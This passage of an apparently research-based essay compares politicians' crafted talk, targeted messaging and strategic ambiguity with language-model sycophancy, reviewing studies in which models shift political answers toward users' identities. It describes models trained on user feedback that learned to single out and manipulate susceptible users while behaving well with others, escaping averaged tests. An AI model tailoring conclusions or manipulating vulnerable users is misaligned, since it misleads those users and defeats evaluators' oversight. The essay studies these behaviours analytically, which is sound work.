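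In one of Hager and Hilbig's examples, the cabinet received a report that Germans were particularly worried about rising energy prices. Six days later, a press release said that Merkel sympathised with citizens' concerns about electricity prices. The statement counts as moving toward public opinion, but it doesn't commit the government to anything, so it could equally be an example of crafted talk.

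The rating scale leaves the same doubt about the average result. A score of 0 meant the speech had no bearing on the opinions in the report, and the average score was only 0.08. A move from 0 to mild agreement in one speech in five would produce the whole effect, even if no politician reversed a position. Ministers may have started to mention subjects on which they already agreed with the public.

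Some real changes of position are still plausible. Agreement rose clearly on less prominent topics, where a politician risks less by shifting, but not on prominent ones. This difference is uncertain, however. Jacobs and Shapiro studied some of the most prominent and partisan fights of the 1990s. Merkel's party also saw itself as centrist, while Jacobs and Shapiro think American politicians neglected the centre because of growing polarisation.

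Politicians may also follow the public on which issues to discuss while resisting it on policy. *Who Leads?* found such a pattern in attention to issues on social media. When Republican supporters' attention to an issue rose by 10 points, members of Congress from both parties later raised theirs by about 3 points. The effect in the other direction was about 1 point.

So both findings can be true, because one is mainly about policy and the other is about speech. To test them against each other, researchers would have to check whether the contents of the government's bills, as well as its speeches, changed after a report arrived.

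### Tone and judgement in personalised models

Similarly, a language model that knows something about its user could change only its tone to suit them, or change its judgement as well. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tried to measure the two kinds of change separately in nine models, using five sets of questions.

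Each model answered with and without a short user biography, one of 500 generated from randomly chosen traits such as age, income, education and personality. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then chose which of the two answers was warmer, more tentative, or more accepting of the user's view of the problem. A result of 50% means the biography made no difference. The longer conversations used only Qwen3 235B, which faced ten rounds of objections.

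| Task | Effect on tone | Effect on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Warmer in 66% of comparisons, more tentative in 70% | Accepted the user's framing more in only 27% |
| Moral disputes in which the user was at fault | Warmer in 64%, more tentative in 68% | Almost none: 51% for accepting the framing, 50% for assigning blame |
| Debate, one reply | More tentative in 70% | Not measured separately |
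| Debate, ten rounds | Not measured | More reversals, but only when the user's objections were deeply personal |
| Helping with a long-term goal, ten rounds | Not measured | Gave in to short-term wishes more, again only with deeply personal objections |
| Law and philosophy questions | Not measured | No consistent effect |

Kelley and Riedl conclude that the model's role matters. When given information about the user, models kept or even gained independence as advisers but lost some as peers in an argument. The effect on tone is the best-supported result, since it appeared in most models on both kinds of advice. In a check with Qwen3, a sentence or two of demographic facts made its debate replies more tentative, while an unrelated passage about Washington, DC, did not.

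The evidence for the difference between roles is weaker. In the single-reply debates, "openness" meant hedging and less confident wording, so it was largely another measure of tone. The models also argued positions the researchers had assigned them, so a reversal doesn't show that a model abandoned its own assessment. Although Kelley and Riedl class the long-term goal task as a peer role, the prompt gave the model an adviser's job, helping a client reach the goal, and the model still gave way. Ten rounds of pressure may explain the difference better than the role does.

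Challenging a user's framing can also be poor judgement. A model that knows a user is anxious might blame her anxiety for a problem her landlord is causing. That answer would be less agreeable, but it would still depend too much on who she is.

When the user claimed to believe strongly in a wrong answer to a law or philosophy question, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on average, whether or not the model was given the user's biography. But the biographies contained no party labels, so the experiment can't show what happens when personal details imply a political opinion.

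A change in tone alone can affect what users believe because, as Kelley and Riedl acknowledge, people may take warmth and hedging as agreement.

### Whether a model has anything to sell

Crafted talk requires a goal that stays fixed while the words change. A politician has that goal before she commissions the poll. Ordinary preference training has no equivalent stage, because the reward model gives a single score to the whole answer. If raters like an answer both for its kindness and for its agreement with them, training reinforces both. The model's position can therefore change along with its wording, unless another part of the training, such as a reward for accuracy, prevents it.

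In the long-term goal task, the prompt gave the model a fixed goal, but its responses increasingly followed the user's immediate wishes instead. This is the reverse of crafted talk, in which a skilled politician keeps the goal and finds a more appealing way to argue for it.

The parallel is closer when someone else sets the goal and rewards success, as when El and Zou trained models to win votes for given candidates. A business could also instruct a chatbot to sell a particular product. In both cases, the model does the work of the pollster and speechwriter.

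Researchers could use a model's behaviour to distinguish crafted talk from sycophancy without settling whether the model has goals of its own. They would ask it about one contested policy on behalf of users who start with different views. It would look like crafted talk if the model varied its arguments but always steered users toward the same conclusion, and it would be sycophancy if the conclusion changed with the users' views.

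## Telling different audiences different things

Politicians can give the whole country the same poll-tested slogan, or they can tell different groups different things, which is fairly safe if the groups never compare what they heard. Language models can similarly tailor what they say to each user, and several recent experiments have tested how much they do this.

### Emphasis and contradiction in the senators' letters

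The 2007 immigration bill failed when the Senate voted against ending debate on it, so every senator had a public vote to explain. Many offset an unwelcome vote by adding details the constituent would like, which Grose and colleagues call "compensating." For example, a senator who had voted against moving the bill forward would tell a supporter of reform about his efforts to reunite families and admit more skilled workers.

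Chipman reports that most senators tailored their letters with secondary details like these, while some sent essentially the same letter to both constituents. Senators seem to have rarely contradicted themselves outright, since they were generally open with both sides about their votes. But lying about a recorded vote is risky because anyone can look it up, and the study doesn't show how often senators contradict themselves on matters that never reach a vote.

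Senators can also vote in ways that let them give different audiences different but true accounts of their record. Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, gives the example of a senator who votes for a bill but also votes against ending a filibuster on it. She can then tell the bill's supporters about the first vote and its opponents about the second.

Members of the public who read the letters were more likely to support a senator who tailored her explanation than one who simply explained her vote, and the benefit was greatest among readers who disagreed with the vote. But tailoring also left many readers mistaken about the vote, so some of the extra support may have come from people who thought the senator had voted their way. Some may also have come from people who made an informed choice, because they knew she had voted the other way but liked her other positions.

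### Divisive issues in direct mail

The senators were answering people who had already stated their views. A campaign usually has to guess what people think, and it can also choose who hears about a subject.

In *The Persuadable Voter*, Hillygus and Shields (2008) studied how US presidential candidates use "wedge" issues, which divide the other party's supporters. For example, a Democrat who opposes abortion might vote Republican if she were thinking mainly about that issue. A television advertisement about abortion would also reach voters it might put off, but a campaign can limit its mail to people it expects to agree. Hillygus and Shields found that candidates in 2004 raised wedge issues more in direct mail than in television advertisements.

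This is selective emphasis again, because the candidate can hold the same position on abortion throughout and not mention it to most people. It is still a problem for voters who want to know what a candidate would prioritise in office. Someone who receives only mail about taxes can't tell that her neighbour received only mail about abortion.

### What targeting gains and what a wrong guess costs

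Microtargeting means using data about people to send different messages to small groups or individuals. It helps a candidate only if the data are good enough to match messages to the right voters. In survey experiments reported in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013), voters rarely preferred a candidate who appealed specifically to their group over one who made a general appeal. Voters who saw an appeal meant for another group penalised the candidate, which could cancel any gains from targeting.

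A simple calculation shows how much depends on accuracy. Suppose that a targeted message raises support by g points among people it suits and lowers it by c points among people it doesn't. If the campaign classifies a share a of voters correctly, the average gain is

a·g − (1 − a)·c,

which is positive only when a is greater than c / (g + c). If a good match gains 3 points and a mismatch loses 6, the campaign has to be right about more than 67% of voters to gain anything. If a general message would have gained 1 point with everybody, it has to be right about 78% to do better than that.

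Tappin and colleagues (2023) measured the possible gains from targeting in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. They first tested advertisements about two policies on a sample of Americans, then used machine learning to predict which advertisement would work best on each new participant. Advertisements chosen this way were considerably more persuasive than the alternatives they tried, but mainly for one of the two policies. Using more than one personal characteristic brought no detectable extra benefit. A campaign may therefore get most of the benefit of targeting from a single basic characteristic, such as party affiliation.

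Language models make it easy to write a separate message for every voter, but the evidence so far is mixed on whether this tailoring makes messages more persuasive. In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages using participants' demographic and political details. The messages were persuasive, but not detectably more so than messages GPT-4 had written without those details. However, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found that the model was more persuasive in live debates when it had personal information about its opponent. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger set of experiments, found that personalisation affected persuasion less than how developers had trained and prompted the model.

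Conversation may help a model persuade voters more than a personal profile of them does. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* (Soares, de Almeida and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in which dialogues with a model that advocated a candidate changed voting intentions more than traditional campaign advertisements do. The model can answer each voter's objections as they come up, even if it knows nothing about the voter beforehand.

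In all these experiments, the sender's conclusion was fixed in advance. Studies of identity cues test whether a model changes the conclusion itself to suit the user.

### Models that know only who the user is

Fu and colleagues tested 13 language models on 450 short news items about policy, each containing evidence for both sides. One item reported that stricter air quality standards had been followed by a 22% rise in new renewable energy projects and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance costs. The models had to give an opinion on each item in at most 200 words.

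In one condition, the prompt also described the user as belonging to one of nine political groups defined by the Pew Research Center, from "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". In another, the user argued for one side without revealing any identity. A third included both the group description and the argument. The panel of three language models described earlier rated each answer from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and the researchers subtracted from each rating the rating of the answer to the news item alone.

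All 13 models moved toward the politics of the user's group even when the user had expressed no opinion. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM-4.7 moved a lot, by as much as 9 points to the right for some groups and 7 to the left for others.

A model's sensitivity to identity poorly predicted its sensitivity to opinions. The researchers measured each sensitivity as the difference between how far a right-leaning signal moved the model and how far a left-leaning signal did.

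| Model | Gap from the user's identity | Gap from the user's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative number means that Kimi K2.5 leaned away from the opinion the user had just argued for. Across the 13 models, those that ranked high on one measure tended to rank low on the other (ρ = −0.76). With so few models, the exact correlation is uncertain, but a test that used only stated opinions would still have missed Kimi's sensitivity to identity.

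Knowing both the user's identity and the user's opinion moved the models by less than the sum of the separate effects. The judges found that when a model saw only the news item, 9% of its answers omitted one side's facts while presenting the other's. This rose to 20% when the model also knew the user's identity, 28% when the user stated an opinion, and 39% when it had both. An answer shaped by identity alone is therefore more likely to look balanced than one shaped by a stated opinion. The user is also less likely to notice the shaping, because they stated no opinion for the answer to echo.

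Fu and colleagues describe the identity effect as stereotyping. The user's views were fairly easy to guess in this experiment because the descriptions included the group's political leanings as well as its age and ethnic make-up. Language models also wrote the news items and scored the answers. In a check on 100 answers from the combined condition, the model judges' average ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (r = 0.63).

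### Which parts of an identity matter

A political label seems to affect models' answers far more than the rest of a user's biography. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave models survey questions on subjects such as immigration, abortion and the war in Ukraine. Each question followed one of 2,700 invented user biographies, which varied ideology, race, gender, age and education independently. The analysis covered eight models and questions for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

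Every model gave more liberal answers to self-described liberals and more conservative ones to self-described conservatives. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to the two groups was smallest for Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.61 points) and GPT-6 Luna (0.68), and largest for Qwen 3.6 27B (1.48). Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects. In the open-weight models, ideology accounted for 12% to 37% of the variation in answers that the other factors did not explain, while each other attribute accounted for less than 2%.

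It is reassuring that models don't assume much about a user's politics from her race or age. But it also means one word in her profile could be enough to change a model's answers, much as one characteristic was enough to target Tappin's advertisements.

The study also found unequal treatment that doesn't show up in the positions a model takes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of the prompts with biographies, and it failed to answer conservatives more often than liberals, so the researchers excluded it from the biography analysis. A model that answers one group and declines to answer another is also telling different audiences different things.

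Soares and colleagues ran the widest of these tests, giving 21 models 56 pairs of opposed left-wing and right-wing statements about Brazilian politics. Each model saw one statement at a time and chose one of five replies, from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2). For each pair, the researchers subtracted the left-wing statement's score from the right-wing statement's, which gave a number between −4 and +4. The three conditions were identical except that one included a sentence telling the model that its user identified with the left, one included a sentence telling it that its user identified with the right, and one included neither.

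When the prompt did not state the user's politics, 20 of the 21 models scored on the left of the scale, though some were close to the middle. All 21 shifted toward the user's politics when the prompt stated them, and the great majority crossed from the left half to the right half for a right-wing user. Models shifted most on the economy and security and least on corruption and democratic institutions. A model's size did not predict how far it would shift (R² = 0.04).

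Llama 3.1 8B shifted least, but that is weak evidence that it resists tailoring its opinions. It agreed with more than 90% of the statements in every condition. Since the statements came in opposed pairs, it must have agreed with both statements in at least 80% of the pairs. A model that agrees with nearly everything has little room to shift toward any audience on this measure.

In a news report on the study, *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*, La Banca (2026) writes that the models' answers omit facts that conflict with the user's views. The experiment couldn't have shown this, because the answers contained no facts. Fu's group provides better evidence of omission.

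The choice of method also complicates the comparison with senators. Most senators told both constituents about the same vote and changed the details around it, whereas most of these models changed their position. But a model that must choose between "agree" and "disagree" cannot add compensating details. In a longer answer, it might have kept its position and changed the emphasis, as most senators did. The longer answers in Fu's study suggest that models change both their position and their emphasis.

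### What two weeks of conversation reveal

Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot by political party, so the effects in these experiments may be larger than in ordinary use. Jain and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which 38 students each sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages over two weeks, about whatever they would normally have asked. The students then rated how closely answers on ten political topics, generated with and without this history, matched their own political views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar).

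On average, the history made no significant difference. Ratings rose by 0.18 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and fell by 0.04 for GPT-4.1 Mini. But answers were closer to the student's views when the model could describe those views accurately. Students rated each model's description of their politics from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 for a model that declined to guess. Each extra point of accuracy went with a rise of 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini, which amounts to a difference of 0.40 and 0.24 points between declining to guess and giving a very accurate description.

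That relationship may be partly an artefact. The regression Jain and colleagues describe has no separate term for how a student rated the model's description. A generous student might give high marks to the description and to every political answer, including those written without the history, which would look like tailoring. Comparing the change in each student's ratings with the accuracy of the description would avoid the problem.

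Students gave different ratings to the two answers in 48% of the pairs, sometimes even when the model couldn't describe their politics. So some of the variation between users is probably random or a reaction to something in the history other than politics.

The conversation history had clearer effects on personal advice. Jain and colleagues rewrote ten Reddit posts whose writers had been in the wrong, according to the forum's readers, and counted how often a model failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong. They tested both the full history and a "memory profile", a summary of the user like those many chatbots now keep.

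| Model | Without context | Change with memory profile | Change with full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the researchers suspect this instruction had more influence than the information about the user. Unrelated conversations of the same length also raised the rate, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models may become more agreeable after any long conversation, whoever they are talking to.

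### Following the user or playing a part

People often ask a model to write as a conservative would, and a model that does so is following instructions. Researchers use the term "steerability" for how easily a prompt can change a model's output. Some results that look like sycophancy might only be steerability.

In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish tailoring answers to a user from playing a role. They asked six commercial models to agree, disagree or stay neutral on 418 statements from the Wahl-o-Mat, an official German website that helps voters compare their views with the parties'. Some prompts began with a line such as "I am Friedrich Merz" and gave his party, age, gender and education. Others told the model "You are Friedrich Merz". The researchers expected the models to keep more of their usual position when the user claimed to be the politician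 than when the model was told to be him.

They found no notable difference between the two. When the user claimed to be Merz, then leader of the conservative group in parliament, agreement with his parties' positions rose by 8.7 percentage points. In the published version of the study, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) conclude that such shifts reflect persona-based steerability, not sycophancy. In an earlier study, *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect*, Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues (2024) had interpreted answers to German voter and politician personas as an echo chamber.

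The objection is fair when a prompt leaves it unclear whose opinion the model should give. Someone who says he is Friedrich Merz and then demands "agree" or "disagree" might well want to know what Merz would say. But two prompts can have effects of the same size for different reasons. A model could play Merz when told to be him and defer to him when told that he is the user. The experiment can't distinguish role-play from deference, so the similar effects don't show that sycophancy is absent.

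Other designs are less open to this objection. Soares and colleagues told the model that it was *talking to* a left-wing or right-wing user and asked for its own stance, so it had no part to play. Törnberg and Schimmel's milder cues, which only named the asker's employer, avoid the problem in a similar way. The study by Jain's group is the least open to the objection because it added no description to the conversation history, and it also found the weakest political effect. Explicit labels probably exaggerate how much models tailor their politics in everyday use, though the effect in Jain's study may have been weak because many students' histories contained too little about politics.

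Fu and colleagues also tested role-play by giving five models a political persona of their own, then varying the user's identity and opinion as before. The persona explained up to 25% of the variation in where the answers fell on the political scale, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the answers shifted in response to the user's identity and opinion. If the models had shifted toward users only because they were role-playing the user, having their own persona should have prevented the shift. However, the prompts asked for "an analysis for a user whose background is provided below", which some models may have read as a request to write for that person.

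The best evidence against an innocent explanation comes from users whose arguments contradicted their group labels. When a user from the "Committed Conservatives" group argued for a left-wing position, the open model gpt-oss-120b moved 6.8 points to the right, which no reasonable reading of the user's wishes calls for. Kimi K2.5 moved by a similar amount, but it tends to lean away from stated opinions anyway, so its shift is less clear evidence. The judges agreed with one another less in this condition, and results from two models aren't enough to show how common the behaviour is.

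### Picking out susceptible users

A model could also learn to treat a few users differently while behaving well with everyone else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, only a small minority of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to recognise those users from the conversation and manipulate them, but still gave the others appropriate answers. A test that averaged over all users, or sampled only a few, could easily have missed this.

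Language models played the users in the experiment, so it was a warning about what training on user feedback could do. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew a few months later made the general risk look much more realistic. But OpenAI's account gave no evidence that the model had singled out susceptible people.

### What a campaign pays for and a model gets free

In 2015, Malhotra pointed out that the senators in his study knew only each constituent's position on immigration. He expected messages to become much better tailored as campaigns combined that kind of knowledge with data on party membership, voting habits and opinions. A campaign has to buy or collect these data, decide how to divide up the voters, and write and test a message for each group. Each extra version costs money, which limits how finely a campaign can divide the public.

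A chatbot's users supply the data themselves, often without meaning to. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models the same policy questions in each side's vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change of wording reversed which side the answer supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models, where most of the reversals came from GPT-6 Luna. The paired terms aren't exact synonyms, so a model might reasonably react to the difference in meaning. But many people use their own side's vocabulary out of habit, and they would get an answer closer to that side's view without saying anything about themselves.

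Once a model has picked up the signal, adapting to it takes almost no extra work. The developer doesn't have to write separate versions, or even know that different users are getting different answers. A campaign manager could list the messages her staff had sent, but the closest equivalent for a chatbot is an audit that somebody has to think of running.

Misjudging the audience also has different consequences for campaigns and language models. A voter who gets a letter meant for somebody else may notice and hold it against the candidate, which gives campaigns a reason to be careful. A user whose politics the model has misjudged sees a plausible answer and has nothing to compare it with. Even if she dislikes the answer and gives it a low rating, the rating doesn't reveal that the model misjudged her politics.

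A campaign that tells people different things still wants them all to vote for the same candidate. A model that tailors its opinions to its users pushes liberals one way and conservatives the other, so it might have little effect on an election result and still leave both groups more certain of what they already thought. None of the identity experiments measured this, because they recorded the models' answers and not their effect on users' beliefs.

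## Ambiguous messages that opposed audiences can both accept

A politician speaking on national television has to give every group of voters the same message, so she may look for one that opposed groups will both accept. In the 1968 US presidential campaign, Hubert Humphrey called for "law and order with justice", which offered something both to people who wanted tougher policing and to people who wanted fairer policing. This is strategic ambiguity, deliberate vagueness that lets listeners with opposed views accept the same message. A language model may be in a similar position during training if its raters disagree and it lacks the information to determine which of them will judge its answer.

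### Vagueness as a gamble

Shepsle (1972), in *The Strategy of Ambiguity*, modelled a vague candidate as a lottery among several policies, each with some probability. A precise candidate offers one policy, and voters compare the value of that policy with the average value of what the vague candidate might do.

Suppose that Ann wants more immigration, Ben wants the current level and Carla wants less. One candidate promises to keep the current level. The other promises to "fix immigration", and voters think he is equally likely to increase or reduce it. Each voter gives 10 points to their favourite policy and 0 to a policy two steps away. The election result depends on how many points they give to a policy one step away.

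| Voter | Precise candidate, if one step away is worth 7 | Vague candidate, if one step away is worth 7 | Precise candidate, if one step away is worth 3 | Vague candidate, if one step away is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 10 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Carla | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

If a policy one step away is worth 7, the voters are risk-averse and prefer a compromise to an even chance of winning or losing everything, so the precise candidate wins 3–0. If such a policy is worth 3, Ann and Carla want their own way so intensely that a compromise seems nearly as bad as defeat, so they both gamble on the vague candidate, who wins 2–1.

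But he has to keep them both unsure what he will do. With a compromise worth 3, Ann will support him only if she believes there is more than a 30% chance that he will increase immigration, and Carla only if she believes there is more than a 30% chance that he will reduce it. If a leaked remark convinces everyone that he is 80% likely to increase it, he loses Carla's support and the election.

The vague candidate beats the candidate who offers to keep immigration at its current level, even though that level would beat either alternative in a straight vote. According to *Ambiguity in election games*, by Aragonès and Postlewaite (2002), candidates who care only about winning will be ambiguous in such a case only if voters have intense preferences.

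Callander and Wilson (2008) object that voters are somewhat risk-averse on average, which would make Shepsle's result rare, but the evidence is mixed. *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Tomz and Van Houweling, 2009) cites research that found US voters averse to uncertainty about candidates, other research that found them indifferent to it, and a study in which many Mexican voters willingly took a risk on an untested party.

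### Other reasons to be vague

In 1976, Benjamin Page proposed an explanation for vagueness that doesn't require voters who like gambles. Candidates have limited time and voters have limited attention. A detailed position on a divisive subject pleases some voters and offends others, so candidates spend their time on things nearly everyone wants, such as peace and prosperity, and their positions on divisive subjects stay vague because they hardly discuss them. Page's candidates are vague mainly to avoid losing voters, whereas vagueness can attract voters in Shepsle's model.

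Alesina and Cukierman (1990), in *The Politics of Ambiguity*, consider an incumbent who wants to be re-elected but also has policy aims of his own. He chooses a policy between his own ideal and the other party's. He may also prefer to keep his existing preferences ambiguous by using procedures that make them harder for voters to work out, in some cases even if voters are risk-averse.

*Ambiguity and Extremism in Elections* points out that candidates may need to please donors as well as centrist voters. Primaries give them another reason to be vague, because a candidate who says little in the primary has more freedom to move before the general election without visibly changing position.

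Finally, voters may be too hopeful. Even if Ann and Carla both value a compromise at 7, each will choose the vague candidate if she thinks he is more than 70% likely to agree with her. If both think so, at least one of them is overestimating, because the probabilities that he agrees with Ann and that he agrees with Carla can't add up to more than 100%.

### Whether vagueness costs votes

In August 2007, Tomz and Van Houweling surveyed 1,001 US adults, who placed themselves on a seven-point scale from a large increase in government services to a large decrease. Participants then chose between a candidate who took one of the seven positions and a vague candidate who committed only to a range of three positions. One vague candidate, for example, wanted to increase services but didn't say how much. For half the participants, the candidates had party labels.

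The researchers later replaced some of the vague candidates with precise ones at the midpoint of the same range and counted how many participants switched.

| Candidates and participants | Pairs compared | Effect of vagueness on support |
|---|---|---|
| No party labels | 482 | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| Vague candidate from participant's own party | 114 | +5.3 points |
| Vague candidate from the other party | 136 | 0 |
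| Party labels, independent participants | 179 | +1.7 points (not significant) |

The gain within a candidate's own party amounts to a net six switches, so its size is uncertain. But participants' guesses about where vague candidates really stood help explain the gain. They placed their own party's candidate about a third of a scale point closer to themselves than the midpoint of the range, but didn't place the other party's candidate significantly further away.

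The lottery model fits the results less well. When the precise candidate stood at the midpoint of the vague one's range and neither had a party label, only 32% chose the vague candidate, though people who like gambles should have preferred him. Tomz and Van Houweling caution that vagueness was the only difference between these candidates, so participants may have taken its mention as a criticism. Some people also chose the vague candidate when the precise one offered exactly what they wanted, which neither optimism nor a taste for risk can explain. The researchers suggest that these people valued flexibility.

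No candidate's range covered more than three of the seven points, so none was vague enough to suit voters at both ends. The experiment also asked about only one issue. In Simas's *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, a survey experiment on Kamala Harris's unclear healthcare position before the 2020 election, ambiguity gave her little or no advantage over two Democratic rivals, and among some participants it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren. Voters' optimism about their own party should have helped Harris, because an unclear position leaves more room for it than a clear one.

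Somer-Topcu's *Everything to Everyone* (2014) is a broader but less direct test, based on 241 changes in vote share for 60 parties in nine European countries. She measured how much voters disagreed about where each party stood between left and right, from 0 for full agreement to 1 for an even spread across the scale. A party whose score rose by 0.06 could expect about 2.3 percentage points more of the vote than one whose score fell by 0.04. Moving one point toward the average voter's position was associated with a loss of 2.4 percentage points of the vote.

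Voters can disagree about where a party stands even when its language is clear. Before the 2001 Danish election, the Liberal Party moved to the centre on welfare and to the right on immigration, so voters could place it differently depending on which issue they cared about. Such disagreement could also be a result of a party gaining support, rather than a cause, if people who start supporting it for some other reason assume it shares their views.

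Winning with a broad appeal can also cause trouble later. Germany's Social Democrats campaigned in 1998 with a left-wing chairman, Oskar Lafontaine, and a more moderate candidate for chancellor, Gerhard Schröder. They won, but the government moved toward the centre, and Lafontaine resigned within a year.

### One phrase with two meanings

A multivocal appeal is one message that carries different meanings for different audiences. Unlike a vague message, it can be clear to the people it is meant for. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush used a phrase from a hymn when he said there was "wonder-working power" in the goodness, idealism and faith of the American people. Mendoza-Denton (2023) reports in *Currents of Innuendo Converge on an American Path to Political Hate* that the political scientist Bethany Albertson found that 89% of Pentecostals recognised the phrase, compared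 with 9% of a more general sample.

Albertson also tested whether the phrase won support. She showed people an advertisement for a fictitious congressional candidate. The advertisement's last line contained either the hymn's phrase, an openly religious appeal, or no religious language. People rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely they were to vote for him.

| Audience | Hymn phrase | Open religious appeal | No religious language |
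|---|---|---|---|
| Pentecostals who knew the phrase | 3.51 | 3.42 | 3.27 |
| General sample | 3.21 | 3.03 | 3.35 |

The differences among Pentecostals fall just short of statistical significance, though their first impressions of the candidate followed the same order more clearly. In the general sample, the candidate scored highest when he left religion out, lower when he used the hymn phrase, and lowest when he made the open appeal, so even the coded version may have hurt him slightly.

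People who worked for Bush disagree about whether he was speaking in code. David Kuo, a former White House official, wrote in a memoir that Bush's speeches included phrases only evangelicals would recognise, according to Religion News Service. Bush's speechwriter Michael Gerson told an interviewer, "These aren't code words. They are our culture." Different audiences can hear different things even when the speaker didn't plan it.

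Coded appeals can also concern race. *White by Another Name?* reports four preregistered experiments with 4,307 participants. In one, White Christians thought that a politician who said he was worried about anti-Christian bias would be more willing to fight for White people.

A politician can remain ambiguous for a whole career. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, describe how Cosimo de' Medici dominated Florence while revealing very little about what he wanted. He held public office only briefly and hardly ever gave a speech. After hearing a passionate plea, he would typically say little more than "Yes my son, I shall look into that." Florentines saw the Medici as champions of newly risen families, but his party combined groups with contradictory interests.

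Padgett and Ansell call this style "robust action". Because people could interpret each of Cosimo's actions in several coherent ways, he kept his options open while his opponents had to commit themselves. This depended on his position as well as his manner, because the Medici alone connected parts of the Florentine elite that otherwise had few ties to one another, so requests had to come to him. Ambiguity also may not always hide a settled position, since Padgett and Ansell argue that Cosimo had no single overriding goal and did not set out to take over the state. However, they are interpreting a single success, and others may have failed with the same approach.

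### Telling honest vagueness from concealment

Some vagueness is accurate. A minister who doesn't yet know what the budget will allow should give a range, because a precise promise would be more misleading. Coalition partners may also promise a "fair and sustainable" asylum system, agreeing to set up a new agency but leaving the number of places for later. Neither deceives the other if both know what they have left open.

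Their voters could still be deceived. One way to check is to ask each audience what it expects the speaker to do. If supporters and opponents of immigration both answer "she hasn't decided", and she hasn't, her vagueness is honest. If each side is confident that she agrees with it, at least one side is wrong. She is concealing something if she has already made up her mind and knows how they understood her.

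A speaker can also remove the doubt by adding "I haven't decided" or "we still disagree about the numbers". This does little harm to an honestly vague message, but it removes most of the appeal of one that works because each side assumes the speaker agrees with it.

### What pooled approval should reward

Suppose a model can answer a question about immigration by supporting more of it, by supporting less, or vaguely. Half of its raters want more and half want less, and nothing in the prompt reveals which kind of rater will judge the answer. Let *s* be the probability that a rater chooses an answer on their own side over the vague one, and *t* the probability that a rater chooses the vague answer over one on the other side. The vague answer then beats either of the others with probability

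½(1 − s) + ½t = ½ + ½(t − s).

The ambiguous answer wins more than half the time when *t* is greater than *s*, that is, when raters reject disagreement more reliably than they reward agreement. If *s* is 70% and *t* is 90%, it wins 60% of the time, even though every group of raters prefers a different answer.

A reward model fitted to these choices would score the vague answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher than the others. Under the optimisation formula used earlier, a model that originally gave the vague answer 20% of the time would give it 36% of the time after weak optimisation (β = 0.5) and 94% of the time after strong optimisation (β = 0.1).

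If the prompt reveals the rater's view, the reward favours tailoring, because the same raters choose the answer on their own side over the vague one 70% of the time. The same preferences could therefore train a model to be vague when raters' views are hidden, or to tell people what they want to hear when their views are visible. The mix of raters also matters, since with these numbers the answer supporting more immigration would beat the vague one if more than two-thirds of raters wanted more immigration.

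This prediction draws more on Page than on Shepsle. If raters treated a vague answer as an even gamble between agreement and disagreement, its value would be halfway between the two, so *s* and *t* in the reward formula would be equal and vagueness would have no advantage. Vagueness has an advantage if raters interpret the answer optimistically, as partisans do with their own party's candidates, or if avoiding offence counts for more than giving pleasure.

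Raters may also dislike vague answers for being unhelpful. If *s* were 90% and *t* were 60%, the vague answer would win 35% of the time. Both sides can also accept an answer that isn't vague, and a clear account of the best arguments on both sides might do better.

The experiments on identity cues don't test this prediction. Fu's group, Kelley and Riedl, and Törnberg and Schimmel all studied finished models, so their results can't show whether preference training made the answers vaguer. Kelley and Riedl found that models became more tentative when given information about the user, which doesn't suggest that hedging comes mainly from a lack of information about the reader. But the user biographies in their study didn't reveal political views. Observing that a chatbot avoids taking sides wouldn't be enough to confirm the prediction either, because OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models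 to be reticent about politics.

To test this properly, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same comparisons, stating the raters' politics in one copy's prompts but not the other's. They would then show the answers to liberals and conservatives and ask what position each answer takes. If both groups said "none", the model would be openly neutral. If each group thought the model agreed with it, training would have produced the kind of ambiguity that helps candidates. For questions of fact, researchers could also ask the model for a probability. A model that gives a claim a 90% probability when asked for a number, but otherwise writes only that "experts disagree", is leaving out something its readers would want to know.

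## How contradictory messages are exposed

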